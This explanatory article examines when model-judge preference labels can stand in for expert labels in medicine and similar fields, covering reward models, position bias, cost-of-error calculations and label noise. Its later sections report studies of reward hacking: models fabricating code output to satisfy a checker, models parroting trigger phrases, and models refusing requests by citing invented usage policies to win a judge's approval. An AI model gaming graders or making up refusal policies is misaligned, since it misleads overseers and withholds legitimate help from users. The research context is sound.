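# When AI-generated preference labels can replace expert judgement in high-stakes work

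## What preference labels are and how a model produces them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. AI companies collect hundreds of thousands of these labels to train language models and to compare them. People used to supply nearly all of the labels, but language models now supply many, often for less than a cent each. Anyone who needs labels in medicine, law or finance therefore has to ask when a model's label can replace a professional's.

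A patient asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee while on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Response A warns against it because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. It says paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller and advises the patient to check with the clinic that monitors their warfarin. Response B is friendlier and better organised, but it recommends ibuprofen with food and gives the usual dose, along with some sensible advice about ice and rest. A pharmacist comparing the two readily picks A. That choice, stored with the question and both responses, is the preference label.

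The label is relative. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense. If response A had missed the bleeding risk and merely suggested a lower dose of ibuprofen, the pharmacist might still have preferred it to B, and the record would be the same. Some labelling schemes ask for more detail, on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice before they train on it.

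The pharmacist is an expert, which here means a person qualified in the relevant field. A crowd worker labels for pay, usually through an online platform, and follows written instructions without needing a qualification in the subject. A crowd worker could reasonably prefer response B, which reads better and answers the question the patient asked. Work is high-stakes when a mistake of that kind can seriously damage someone's health, legal position or finances.

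### What the labels are for

The classic use is to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number for the quality of the response. Developers then adjust a language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that its responses earn higher numbers. But the labels are choices between pairs, and the reward model has to score responses one at a time. Something must connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model:

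P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the warning about warfarin a score of 1.5 and the friendly recommendation of ibuprofen a score of 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) = 1 / (1 + 0.30) = 0.77, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the warning 77% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would also give 77%.

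Training compares this prediction with the label. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the rater chose. With the pharmacist's label, the loss is −ln(0.77), about 0.26, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If a careless rater had chosen the ibuprofen recommendation, the loss would have been −ln(0.23), about 1.46, and training would have pushed the scores the other way, more than three times as hard. The size of the push is one minus the predicted probability of the chosen response, so it would be 0.77 for the wrong label, compared with 0.23 for the right one.

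Developers can also skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation and related methods, they train the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one.

The third use is comparing two finished systems, which involves no training. An evaluator gives both systems the same prompts, collects a label for each pair of responses and counts how often each system wins. Many of these labels come from model judges, which are language models that compare or grade responses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on models from the chip maker NVIDIA, includes results on GDPVal, a test made of realistic workplace tasks. A committee of three models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) judges the responses. A wrong label in such a comparison doesn't change either system,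 but it can lead a hospital or a law firm to buy the worse one.

### How a model judge labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure in detail. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback; in "RLAIF" the feedback comes from an AI.) The judge first receives a prompt that opens with instructions, which can be as short as a request to name the better response or as long as the guidelines a company gives its human raters. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the patient's question, the two responses under the headings "1" and "2", and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=".

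The developer may first end the prompt by asking the judge to explain which response is better, then append the explanation to the prompt and ask for the verdict. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, this raised agreement with human raters from 76.1% to 77.5% when the instructions were short. Adding worked examples mostly did not help.

The model's verdict is a pair of probabilities, one for each response. Before a language model outputs anything, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The developer takes the probabilities of "1" and "2" and ignores the rest. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.54 and "2" has a probability of 0.06, with the remaining 0.40 spread over tokens that don't answer the question. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.90 and 0.10. This is a soft label, which favours response 1 with a probability of 0.90,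 whereas a hard label would record only that response 1 won. Other developers mark the options "(A)" and "(B)" and do the same calculation with the probabilities of the letters.

So far the judge has received the responses in only one order, and the order affects the result a good deal. Running the whole procedure again with the responses swapped and averaging the results corrects for this. Here is how that might work for the warfarin question.

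| Run | Shown first | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Probability for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | The warning | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Swapped order | The ibuprofen recommendation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | | | | 0.65 |

If order made no difference, the second run would have given "1" a probability of 0.10, because the ibuprofen recommendation was now first. Instead, the judge picked the first answer in both runs. A developer would have recorded a confident, correct label from the original order alone, but would have recorded the dangerous answer as better from the swapped order alone. Averaged over both runs, the warning's probability is 0.65, so it is still narrowly preferred.

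The example is invented, but the effect is real. Lee and colleagues measured how often their judges picked the same position after the two options were swapped: 18% of the time for the largest of three models from Google's PaLM 2 family, 21% for the middle one and 56% for the smallest. The favoured position also varied. When the largest model stuck to a position, it was the first in 94% of cases, while the two smaller models nearly always stuck to the second. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming its direction. These are old models, but checking both orders remains current practice. *ConsistRM* (2026), a paper on training model judges, reports results on one benchmark under a rule that gives the judge a point only if its verdict is right in both orders, so the judge in the table would score zero.

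Unlike the strict rule, averaging can hide position bias. A judge that gives the warning 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other averages 0.50, as does a judge that gives it 0.50 both times. The first judge is responding almost entirely to position, while the second finds the responses equally good. This is also a reason to hesitate before reading a soft label as a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the label is to be right.

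### Where the practice came from

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced AI feedback into chatbot training. The team, at the company Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harmfulness. They kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and had a language model produce another 182,831 for harmlessness. The model judged each pair of responses by one principle, drawn at random from a written "constitution" of 16. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

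Soft labels worked much better than hard ones in these experiments. But when the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it put almost all the probability on the option it had argued for, so the soft labels came out close to 0 or 1 even when the case was unclear. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the labels, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest edge of that range. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, but they settled on 40% and 60%, which helped more. A probability of 0.98 thus became 0.60. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model needs a score difference of about 3.9 to fit a label of 0.98 but only about 0.4 to fit a label of 0.60, so clamping kept the direction of each verdict but discarded most of its strength. Without clamping, the trained assistants drifted towards more extreme responses.

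Crowd workers then compared the finished assistants in conversation. In these comparisons, assistants trained with AI labels were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained with human labels alone. This was encouraging, but the study was not designed to compare the two kinds of label on equal terms.

Lee and colleagues trained one version of a small model on human labels and another on labels from a larger model, then asked human raters to rank the results. Raters preferred the AI-feedback version to the starting model 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for the human-feedback version. When the two versions were compared directly, the AI-feedback version won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue, neither distinguishable from an even split. After adjusting for response length, which tends to sway raters, the figures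 were 47% and 50%. In a separate test, raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback version's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback version.

Lee and colleagues' results are not enough to show that AI labels are as good as human ones. The summaries were of Reddit posts, the dialogue was general, and the raters had no professional qualification in the subjects discussed. Raters can check a summary against the original post, but they can judge the warfarin answers only by what they already know, and most people don't know much about warfarin. If raters can't see the error in response B, they will rate a system that makes such errors as highly as one that avoids them. In their statement on the paper's wider impact, Lee and colleagues named medicine, law and employment as fields that call for extreme caution, and wrote that human experts, trained to assign preferences under strict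 policies, should remain the gold standard there.

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, gives some reason to take the warning seriously. The team trained a model on labels from an early version of ChatGPT, which judged each pair of responses in both orders and wrote out its reasoning. In comparisons, human evaluators preferred the model's responses more often after training, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58%, because the responses had improved in style and become less correct. When the team checked samples of the labels by hand, ChatGPT had agreed with people on 78% of open questions but on only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would have done about as well. The team then gave ChatGPT the standard answers to those problems, so that it could separate correct responses from wrong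 ones before comparing style. With the new labels, satisfaction rose by 2.08% over the original model.

The version of ChatGPT in that study is long obsolete, and a 2026 judge would do far better on the same multiple-choice questions. But the same kind of failure can still be missed, because many comparisons report a simple count of wins, and by that measure the first model would have looked like a success.

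### AI feedback in 2026

Developers now routinely use AI feedback in training. They more often let the judge reason at length and then state its choice, where they used to read its preference from the probabilities of two letters. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA report, the judge works through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. It does this for every pair among the responses that the model in training produces to a prompt. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so the number of labels grows quickly, and the judge has to produce them while training runs, which is faster than any panel of people could.

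Other developers ask the judge to grade a single response instead of comparing two. Lee and colleagues had already tried this with a judge that rated each response from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, and used the result directly as the training reward. Judges now usually work from a rubric, a list of criteria written for the task or the individual prompt. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek no longer trains a conventional reward model for tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained grades responses using rubrics, and the company needs only a small set of human annotations.

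*From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) trains a model for medical reasoning and has a second model, Kimi K2.6, grade its written arguments between 0 and 1 for specific evidence, logical progression, support for the answer, and completeness. A highly rated argument earns a reward only if the final answer also matches a reference answer. Otherwise it earns a penalty, because a judge that sees only the text could give a high grade to a fluent argument for a wrong conclusion. This safeguard works for exam-style questions with known answers, but it can't be used for the warfarin question until someone qualified writes a reference answer.

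Lambert reports that companies still regard good human data as a major technical advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Tired raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out with enough labels. A model judge that undervalues warnings about bleeding may do so in every conversation it labels, in which case collecting more of its labels doesn't help.

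### What an expert's time costs

People take the risk of using AI labels mostly because they cost less. Lee and colleagues put the price of a human label at $0.67 and that of an AI label at $0.06, including reasoning and both orders of the responses. Their human price came from a commercial service for simple classification and left out any premium for expertise. The gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and one AI label costs less than $0.01. He describes a contract for human preference data worth about $500,000 as a small one.

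Expert labels cost far more than model labels. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists, and note that some tasks take several hours. If an oncologist needs ten minutes to compare two answers, 1,000 comparisons take 167 hours and cost about $83,000 at $500 an hour. Having three oncologists label each pair, to see where they disagree, raises the cost to $250,000. A model judge could label the same 1,000 pairs in both orders for less than $20.

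Expert labelling takes clinical time as well as money, since an oncologist who spends a month on comparisons is not seeing patients. A model judge does not remove the expense entirely. Unell and colleagues observe that its labels have to be compared with human labels to find out whether they are reliable. In oncology, those human labels come from the same oncologists at the same hourly rate.

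## Working out what a wrong label would cost

Paying an oncologist to check labels is worthwhile only if it prevents errors that would cost more than the oncologist's time. To decide how many labels the oncologist should check, a team needs to estimate how much harm a wrong label could do and set a limit on how much of that harm it will accept.

The team should set the limit before it compares any labels. Suppose it first learns that a model judge agrees with its oncologists on 94% of pairs, and only then discusses whether that is enough. Everyone knows that a "yes" would save tens of thousands of dollars, and they can easily find reasons to accept the number. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests how often language models leave out medical advice that a patient needs, shows the effect of committing in advance. All six models had an average omission score above zero, but under the statistical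 analysis the researchers had registered beforehand, the result was significant for only five.

The limit should not be a single error rate, because that counts a fatal mistake the same as a trivial one. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline to answer. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong one lost points depending on the harm it could do. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 61%, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher overall because GPT-5.6 Sol more often answered questions it should have declined.

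### Three kinds of wrong label

A critical miss is a label that accepts or prefers a response an expert would reject as seriously harmful, such as the ibuprofen recommendation for the patient on warfarin. Such responses are often harmful because of what they leave out. For *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases drawn from real consultations between doctors. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in AI recommendations scored against these ratings. A judge could find no false statement in either of two recommendations and still prefer the one that leaves out that the patient needs to go to hospital.

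A judge can also reject a good answer that only looks unsafe. Suppose the patient with the sore knee takes no other medicine. One answer gives the usual dose of ibuprofen, and the other refuses to discuss painkillers without an appointment. Preferring the refusal leaves the patient in pain and wastes a clinic's time. Caution can also be dangerous. In Wu and colleagues' cases, doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm 37% of the time. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) counts needless refusals separately from critical failures and gives the refusals a lower priority.

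Often both answers are acceptable, and the judge does little damage by picking the one an expert likes slightly less. When most pairs are like this, these disagreements can account for most of the judge's errors but very little of the total damage.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 of 10,000 answer pairs contain a dangerous answer. The judge mislabels 5% of the 9,800 ordinary pairs and 10% of the dangerous ones, making 490 ordinary errors and 20 critical misses, an overall error rate of 5.1%. Suppose also that each ordinary error costs 1, whether the judge rejected a good answer or just picked the slightly worse of two, and that each critical miss costs 500. The ordinary errors then cost 490 and the critical misses 10,000, so the critical misses account for about 95% of the expected cost.

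An expert charges 20 per pair and mislabels 2% of the dangerous pairs and 2% of the rest. The team can keep all the judge's labels, have the expert relabel only the dangerous pairs, or have the expert label every pair.

| Who labels | Expert fees | Cost of ordinary errors | Cost of critical misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0 | 490 | 10,000 | 10,490 |
| Expert on dangerous pairs, judge on the rest | 4,000 | 490 | 2,000 | 6,490 |
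| Expert only | 200,000 | 196 | 2,000 | 202,196 |

Reviewing the dangerous pairs saves 4,000. Reviewing the other 9,800 as well costs another 196,000 and prevents only 294 minor errors.

Another judge might err on 2% of ordinary pairs but on half of the dangerous ones. Its error rate would be about 3%, lower than the first judge's 5.1%, but its mistakes would cost 50,196, nearly five times as much.

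### When to ask the expert

The same reasoning works for a single pair. Let m be the chance that the model's label is wrong, e the chance that the expert's label would be wrong, L the loss from a wrong label, and c the price of a review. Keeping the model's label has an expected cost of m × L. Asking the expert has an expected cost of e × L + c, since experts make mistakes too. Asking is therefore cheaper when

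(m − e) × L > c

In the example, reviewing a dangerous pair saves (0.10 − 0.02) × 500 = 40 on average, twice the 20 that the review costs. Reviewing an ordinary pair saves (0.05 − 0.02) × 1 = 0.03. Even if the judge got every ordinary pair wrong, a review would save only 0.98 and cost 20.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when every error costs the same and asking is free, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They note that a fee for each query is easy to add. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) covers several experts, each with their own error rate and fee. The most accurate expert is not always the right one to ask. Asking a general pharmacist who errs on 4% of dangerous pairs and charges 5 has an expected cost of 0.04 × 500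 + 5 = 25, compared with 30 for the expert in the example.

According to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), further information is worth buying exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than its price. If seeing the patient's record would cut the pharmacist's error rate from 4% to 2%, the record is worth up to 10. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability changes over time by using their current chance of being right. If a long session raised the example expert's error rate from 2% to 7%, a review would save only 15 and no longer be worth its price of 20.

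The rule is closely related to one for machines that read printed characters, which can reject a blurred character instead of guessing. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned weights to the consequences of the machine's decisions in advance and minimised the expected total. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a character if it gives the most likely reading a probability below a threshold. If an error has weight 1 and a rejection has weight c, the threshold is 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where a label stands if its probability is above 0.8. Labels with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 are therefore treated the same.

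Chow's rule is the special case in which rejection has a fixed cost, as it would if the expert never erred. Under that rule, the model's label on a dangerous pair would be accepted only if its chance of being right exceeded 1 − 20/500, or 96%. The threshold drops to 94% in the example because the expert errs 2% of the time.

These thresholds work well only if the probabilities are accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that in practice nobody knows the probabilities exactly, and the costs are usually unknown too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A labelling team could similarly use data to choose one threshold for questions about doses and another for questions about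 diet.

For now it is safer to apply the costs to the judge's output than to put them in its prompt. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked for a verdict of high or low diabetes risk, stating the relative cost of a missed case and a false alarm. If a missed case is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the model should flag any patient whose risk is above 1/21, or about 5%. The verdicts shifted in the right direction for both kinds of cost, and in the right order, in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. The models were old ones, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but Lei and colleagues also got inconsistent results when they told newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to consider the risk of each question before answering.

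### Recognising the dangerous pairs

In the example, the team already knew which 200 pairs were dangerous. In practice, it needs a screen to find them, perhaps a list of drug names or a second model, and the screen will make mistakes. Suppose it catches 180 of the 200 and raises false alarms on 1% of the ordinary pairs, which is 98. The total cost is then about 8,850, so the saving shrinks from 4,000 to about 1,640. If the false alarm rate is 5%, the total is about 16,700, well above the cost of having no review.

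Reviewing a flagged pair costs 20. The review prevents an expected loss of 40 if the pair is dangerous and almost nothing if it is a false alarm, so reviewing the flagged pairs is worthwhile only if about half or more are dangerous. This is hard to achieve when danger is rare. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, calculated that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real if 1% of cases contained an error. A higher loss makes false alarms easier to tolerate. If a critical miss cost 5,000 instead of 500, reviewing a dangerous pair would prevent an expected loss of 400, and only 5% of the flagged pairs would need to be dangerous for the reviews to be worthwhile.

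These totals also assume that the judge does no worse than usual on the 20 dangerous pairs that the screen misses. If those are the same 20 pairs that the judge gets wrong, which is plausible when the screen and the judge are similar models, the experts won't prevent any critical misses.

The team also has to say whether its limit is a percentage of all dangerous pairs or of the pairs the screen passes as ordinary. With 98 false alarms, the screen misses 10% of the dangerous pairs, and 0.2% of the pairs it passes are dangerous. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* uses the second measure. This screen would meet a 1% limit by that measure but fail it by the first.

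### How many checks rule out a rare error

If experts check 300 dangerous pairs and find that the judge got every one right, its critical miss rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, that chance is 0.049, so a judge that misses 1% of dangerous pairs would produce a perfect record about one time in 20. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a general shortcut for the upper 95% limit on the rate, which is about 3/n after no events in n cases.

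Only dangerous pairs count towards the 300. They make up 2% of the pairs in the example, so a team drawing pairs at random would need about 15,000 to find enough. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the shortcut also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 pairs concern children, the miss rate in children could still be as high as about 10%, even if the test finds no misses.

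The costs determine how many checks are enough. If the expert never erred, expert review would cost more than it saved once the judge's miss rate fell below the cost of a review divided by the cost of a critical miss. If a review costs 20 and a critical miss costs 500, that threshold is 4%, and 75 checks without a miss would rule out a higher rate. If a critical miss costs 50,000, the threshold falls to 0.04%, and the team needs 7,500 checks without a miss.

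However, the upper limit is not an estimate of the miss rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in cost calculations to be conservative can backfire. A team that assumes the judge's miss rate is 1% after 300 perfect checks may pay for reviews that prevent very little. The paper recommends using everything known about the likely rate and carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation.

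### Who bears the loss

A developer pays for expert labels, but patients suffer most of the harm from critical misses. If the developer counts only its own losses, such as refunds and lawsuits, it will buy too little review. Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, which shifts more of the losses away from the company that decides how carefully to check its labels. A law firm's client is in a similar position to the patient when bad advice about a deadline ends a claim.

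People also disagree about severity when they have nothing to gain. Lei and colleagues had models rank mistakes by severity and compared the result with 25 people's judgements on 1,500 cases. The correlation between the rankings was 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. The penalty for an unnecessary refusal is also a matter of judgement. Lei and colleagues' ranking of the 20 models hardly changed when they varied this penalty between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially when it was 16 or higher.

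A team doesn't always have to agree on the cost of a critical miss. In the original example, reviewing the dangerous pairs is worthwhile whenever a critical miss costs more than 20/0.08 = 250. Someone who puts the cost at 400 and someone who puts it at 4,000 can both support the review, and only someone who puts it below 250 has a reason to object.

### Starting from a severity scale

Medicine already has scales that can help set the weights. NCC MERP (2022), the American council on medication errors, publishes an index that sorts errors into nine categories, from A (circumstances that could cause an error) to I (an error that may have contributed to a death). Wilkes, Zaal and colleagues (2021), in *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, used the index to put a cost on the problems pharmacists found at a Dutch hospital. They gave each category a probability of harm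 and multiplied that probability by €1,099, the average cost of an adverse drug event.

| NCC MERP category | Outcome | Probability of harm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | No error, or an error that did not reach the patient | 0 | €0 |
| C | Reached the patient without harm | 0.01 | €11 |
| D | Needed monitoring, or intervention to prevent harm | 0.1 | €110 |
| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | 0.4 | €440 |
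| F–I | Harm with a hospital stay, permanent harm, life-saving intervention or death | 0.6 | €659 |

This method put the cost of a week of reviews at €7,612 and the savings at about €73,600, including €8,660 in drug costs. The result supports paying pharmacists to check prescriptions, but the prices would be poor weights for labels because the method assigns a death the same cost as a longer hospital stay, and the €1,099 leaves out what the harm means to the patient. Wilkes and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider the patient's perspective and that physicians might have rated the problems differently.

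A labelling team can keep the categories and choose its own weights, but it also has to rate harm that hasn't happened yet. *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients* describes one way to do this. Three senior neonatologists from other hospitals independently assigned each error an NCC MERP category, assuming that it had reached the patient, and the majority decided. The researchers excluded errors without a majority from the main analysis and discussed them individually. A labelling team should keep such cases in its calculation, since they may include mistakes that one expert thinks could kill. In a field without a suitable scale, experts can follow Lei and colleagues' method, which is to take four cases at a time, pick the mistakes that would do the most and the least harm, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the choices.

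The weight for a critical miss should be the severity of the harm multiplied by its probability, because many patients who follow bad advice come to no harm. Suppose one in 100 patients who followed the ibuprofen recommendation would have a serious bleed, and the team gives such a bleed a severity of 50,000. The expected loss is then 500, the figure in the example. If a review's weight of 20 represents ten minutes of an oncologist's time, about $83, the team has valued the bleed at roughly $208,000.

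## What wrong labels do to a model trained on them

One wrong label among thousands hardly changes a reward model. Wrong labels do more damage when they share a bias than when they are random, because random errors partly cancel out.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose that a share p of expert labels would favour response A over response B, and that some careless process then flips each label with probability e, whatever the responses contain. A label for A can come about in two ways. Either the expert favoured A and the label survived, with probability p(1 − e), or the expert favoured B and the label flipped, with probability (1 − p)e. Adding the two gives

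observed preference for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With a true preference for A of p = 0.9 and a label error rate of e = 0.2, the observed preference is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, so A is still well ahead. For a closer pair, with p = 0.6, it is 0.56. As long as e is below 0.5, a higher true preference always gives a higher observed one, and the observed preference for the better response stays above 0.5, so the order of the answers doesn't change.

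Randomly flipped labels make preferences look weaker. If 20% of labels are flipped, a preference of 0.9 appears as 0.74, which reduces the score difference under the Bradley-Terry formula from 2.20 to 1.05. Weaker preferences also take more labels to detect. For nearly even pairs, an error rate of e multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 2.8 when e = 0.2. At e = 0.5, every pair looks like a tie, no matter how many labels are collected.

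A judge could be 98% accurate by labelling 9,800 of 10,000 pairs correctly and reversing the other 200, all of them about drug interactions, because it always prefers the friendlier answer there. On those 200 pairs, e is 1 and the formula gives 1 − p, so a preference of 0.9 for the warning about warfarin becomes a preference of 0.9 for the ibuprofen answer. If the reward model can distinguish questions about interactions from other questions, it learns the wrong rule for them. A judge that errs at random on 2% of pairs has the same accuracy, but it would mislabel only about four of the 200 and leave the preference for the warning at 0.88.

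Human labels can also contain this kind of error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who tend to favour answers that endorse the user's own view. A reward model trained on their labels can learn to reward agreement, even if the prompts cover both sides of every issue and the labels favour neither side overall. If a patient mentioned that ibuprofen had never harmed them, a model trained with that reward model would then agree that it was safe for them.

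### Corrupting labels on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of the error rate directly. They treated one model's scores as the truth, corrupted a chosen share of the labels it produced, and used direct preference optimisation to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model. They then counted how often its summaries and dialogue responses beat those of the untrained version. At error rates below 30%, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons with 45% of its labels wrong, and fell below half only when the labels were random.

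The model is old and small, but a newer study, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), shows why such tolerance can be misleading. It studied choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that their choice has been swapped for the alternative. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page and asked why they had picked it. They missed 91% of the swaps.

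Wu then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 pairs after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. The smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. The average score gap between the better and the worse response shrank much faster, which accuracy barely reflects because it depends only on which response scores higher. The gap halved at a swap rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts halving at about 19% for pairs with a true preference of 0.9 and at 25% for nearly even pairs, so these results are roughly what random flips should produce.

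The loss matters once a developer uses the scores. Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then graded the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The improvement over a random pick shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and disappeared at 50%. But every corrupted model's own scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a team watching only those scores would have thought its selection was working.

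### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In these experiments, the wrong labels were in place before training began. In reinforcement learning, a judge or an automatic checker grades new responses at every step, and the model drifts towards whatever earns a high grade, including responses that were graded highly by mistake.

Most of the evidence on wrong labels comes from tasks where a program or a model checks each answer against a reference or a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such checkers, which can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). If the errors are random, they multiply the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is again 1 − 2e when both rates equal e. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the review covers, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters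 improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. A Llama model of similar size, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using checkers the models could exploit. One faulty checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any response containing "python". Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% with the first and 0.6% with the second, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Responses that opened with "Certainly" mostly still did the arithmetic properly, so the model kept much of its skill. To include "python", the model wrote computer code and then made up the output. Nearly every such response earned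 the full reward, so training did not push the model back towards correct answers.

The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues had a checker accept answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, the trained models' accuracy levelled off early. A checker that accepted errors in only one direction was more accurate at first, but it produced worse models, probably because they learned to overshoot or undershoot. False negatives, where the checker rejected correct answers, were much less harmful. Rejecting every answer in English only delayed training, and one model avoided the rejections by answering in Chinese.

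With a correct checker on every tenth training step, a model that would have plateaued early was only delayed, but preventing a collapse took a correct checker on every second step. If the correct checker is a panel of oncologists, the panel would have to grade half of the training steps.

Model judges have weaknesses like this without anyone planting them. In a run by Zhao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to accept the opening words of a line of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In a study of medical answers graded by rubric, which the review also covers, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65% as training with a weak judge continued.

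*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of several judges on 2,000 answers, half of them correct, and then used some of the judges to train a small model on mathematics. Judges that were 61% and 81% accurate made the model worse, while judges that were 92% and 95% accurate improved it.

These figures do not establish a minimum accuracy for preference labels, because they leave the range between 81% and 92% untested and the judges had a reference answer to compare with. Without it, the 92% judge's accuracy fell to 74%. Random errors also do not easily explain the figures. On a balanced test, 81% accuracy leaves a signal of 0.62, which should slow learning without reversing it. Yan and colleagues attribute the results to bias in the rewards. The judges may also have erred more often on the answers that came up in training than on the test.

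Preference judges are open to the same kind of exploitation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train other models. When the small judge scored responses without reasoning first, its scores kept rising during training while the larger judge's scores began to fall. When the small judge reasoned first, the larger judge also gave the resulting models high scores, but the models earned them by refusing the request, citing an invented usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 rated a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Checking one model judge with another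 is therefore not enough to rule out this kind of exploitation.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of errors decides the outcome and their type hardly matters, but Gupta and Joshi concluded that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the errors. The conclusions are compatible because the experiments varied different things.

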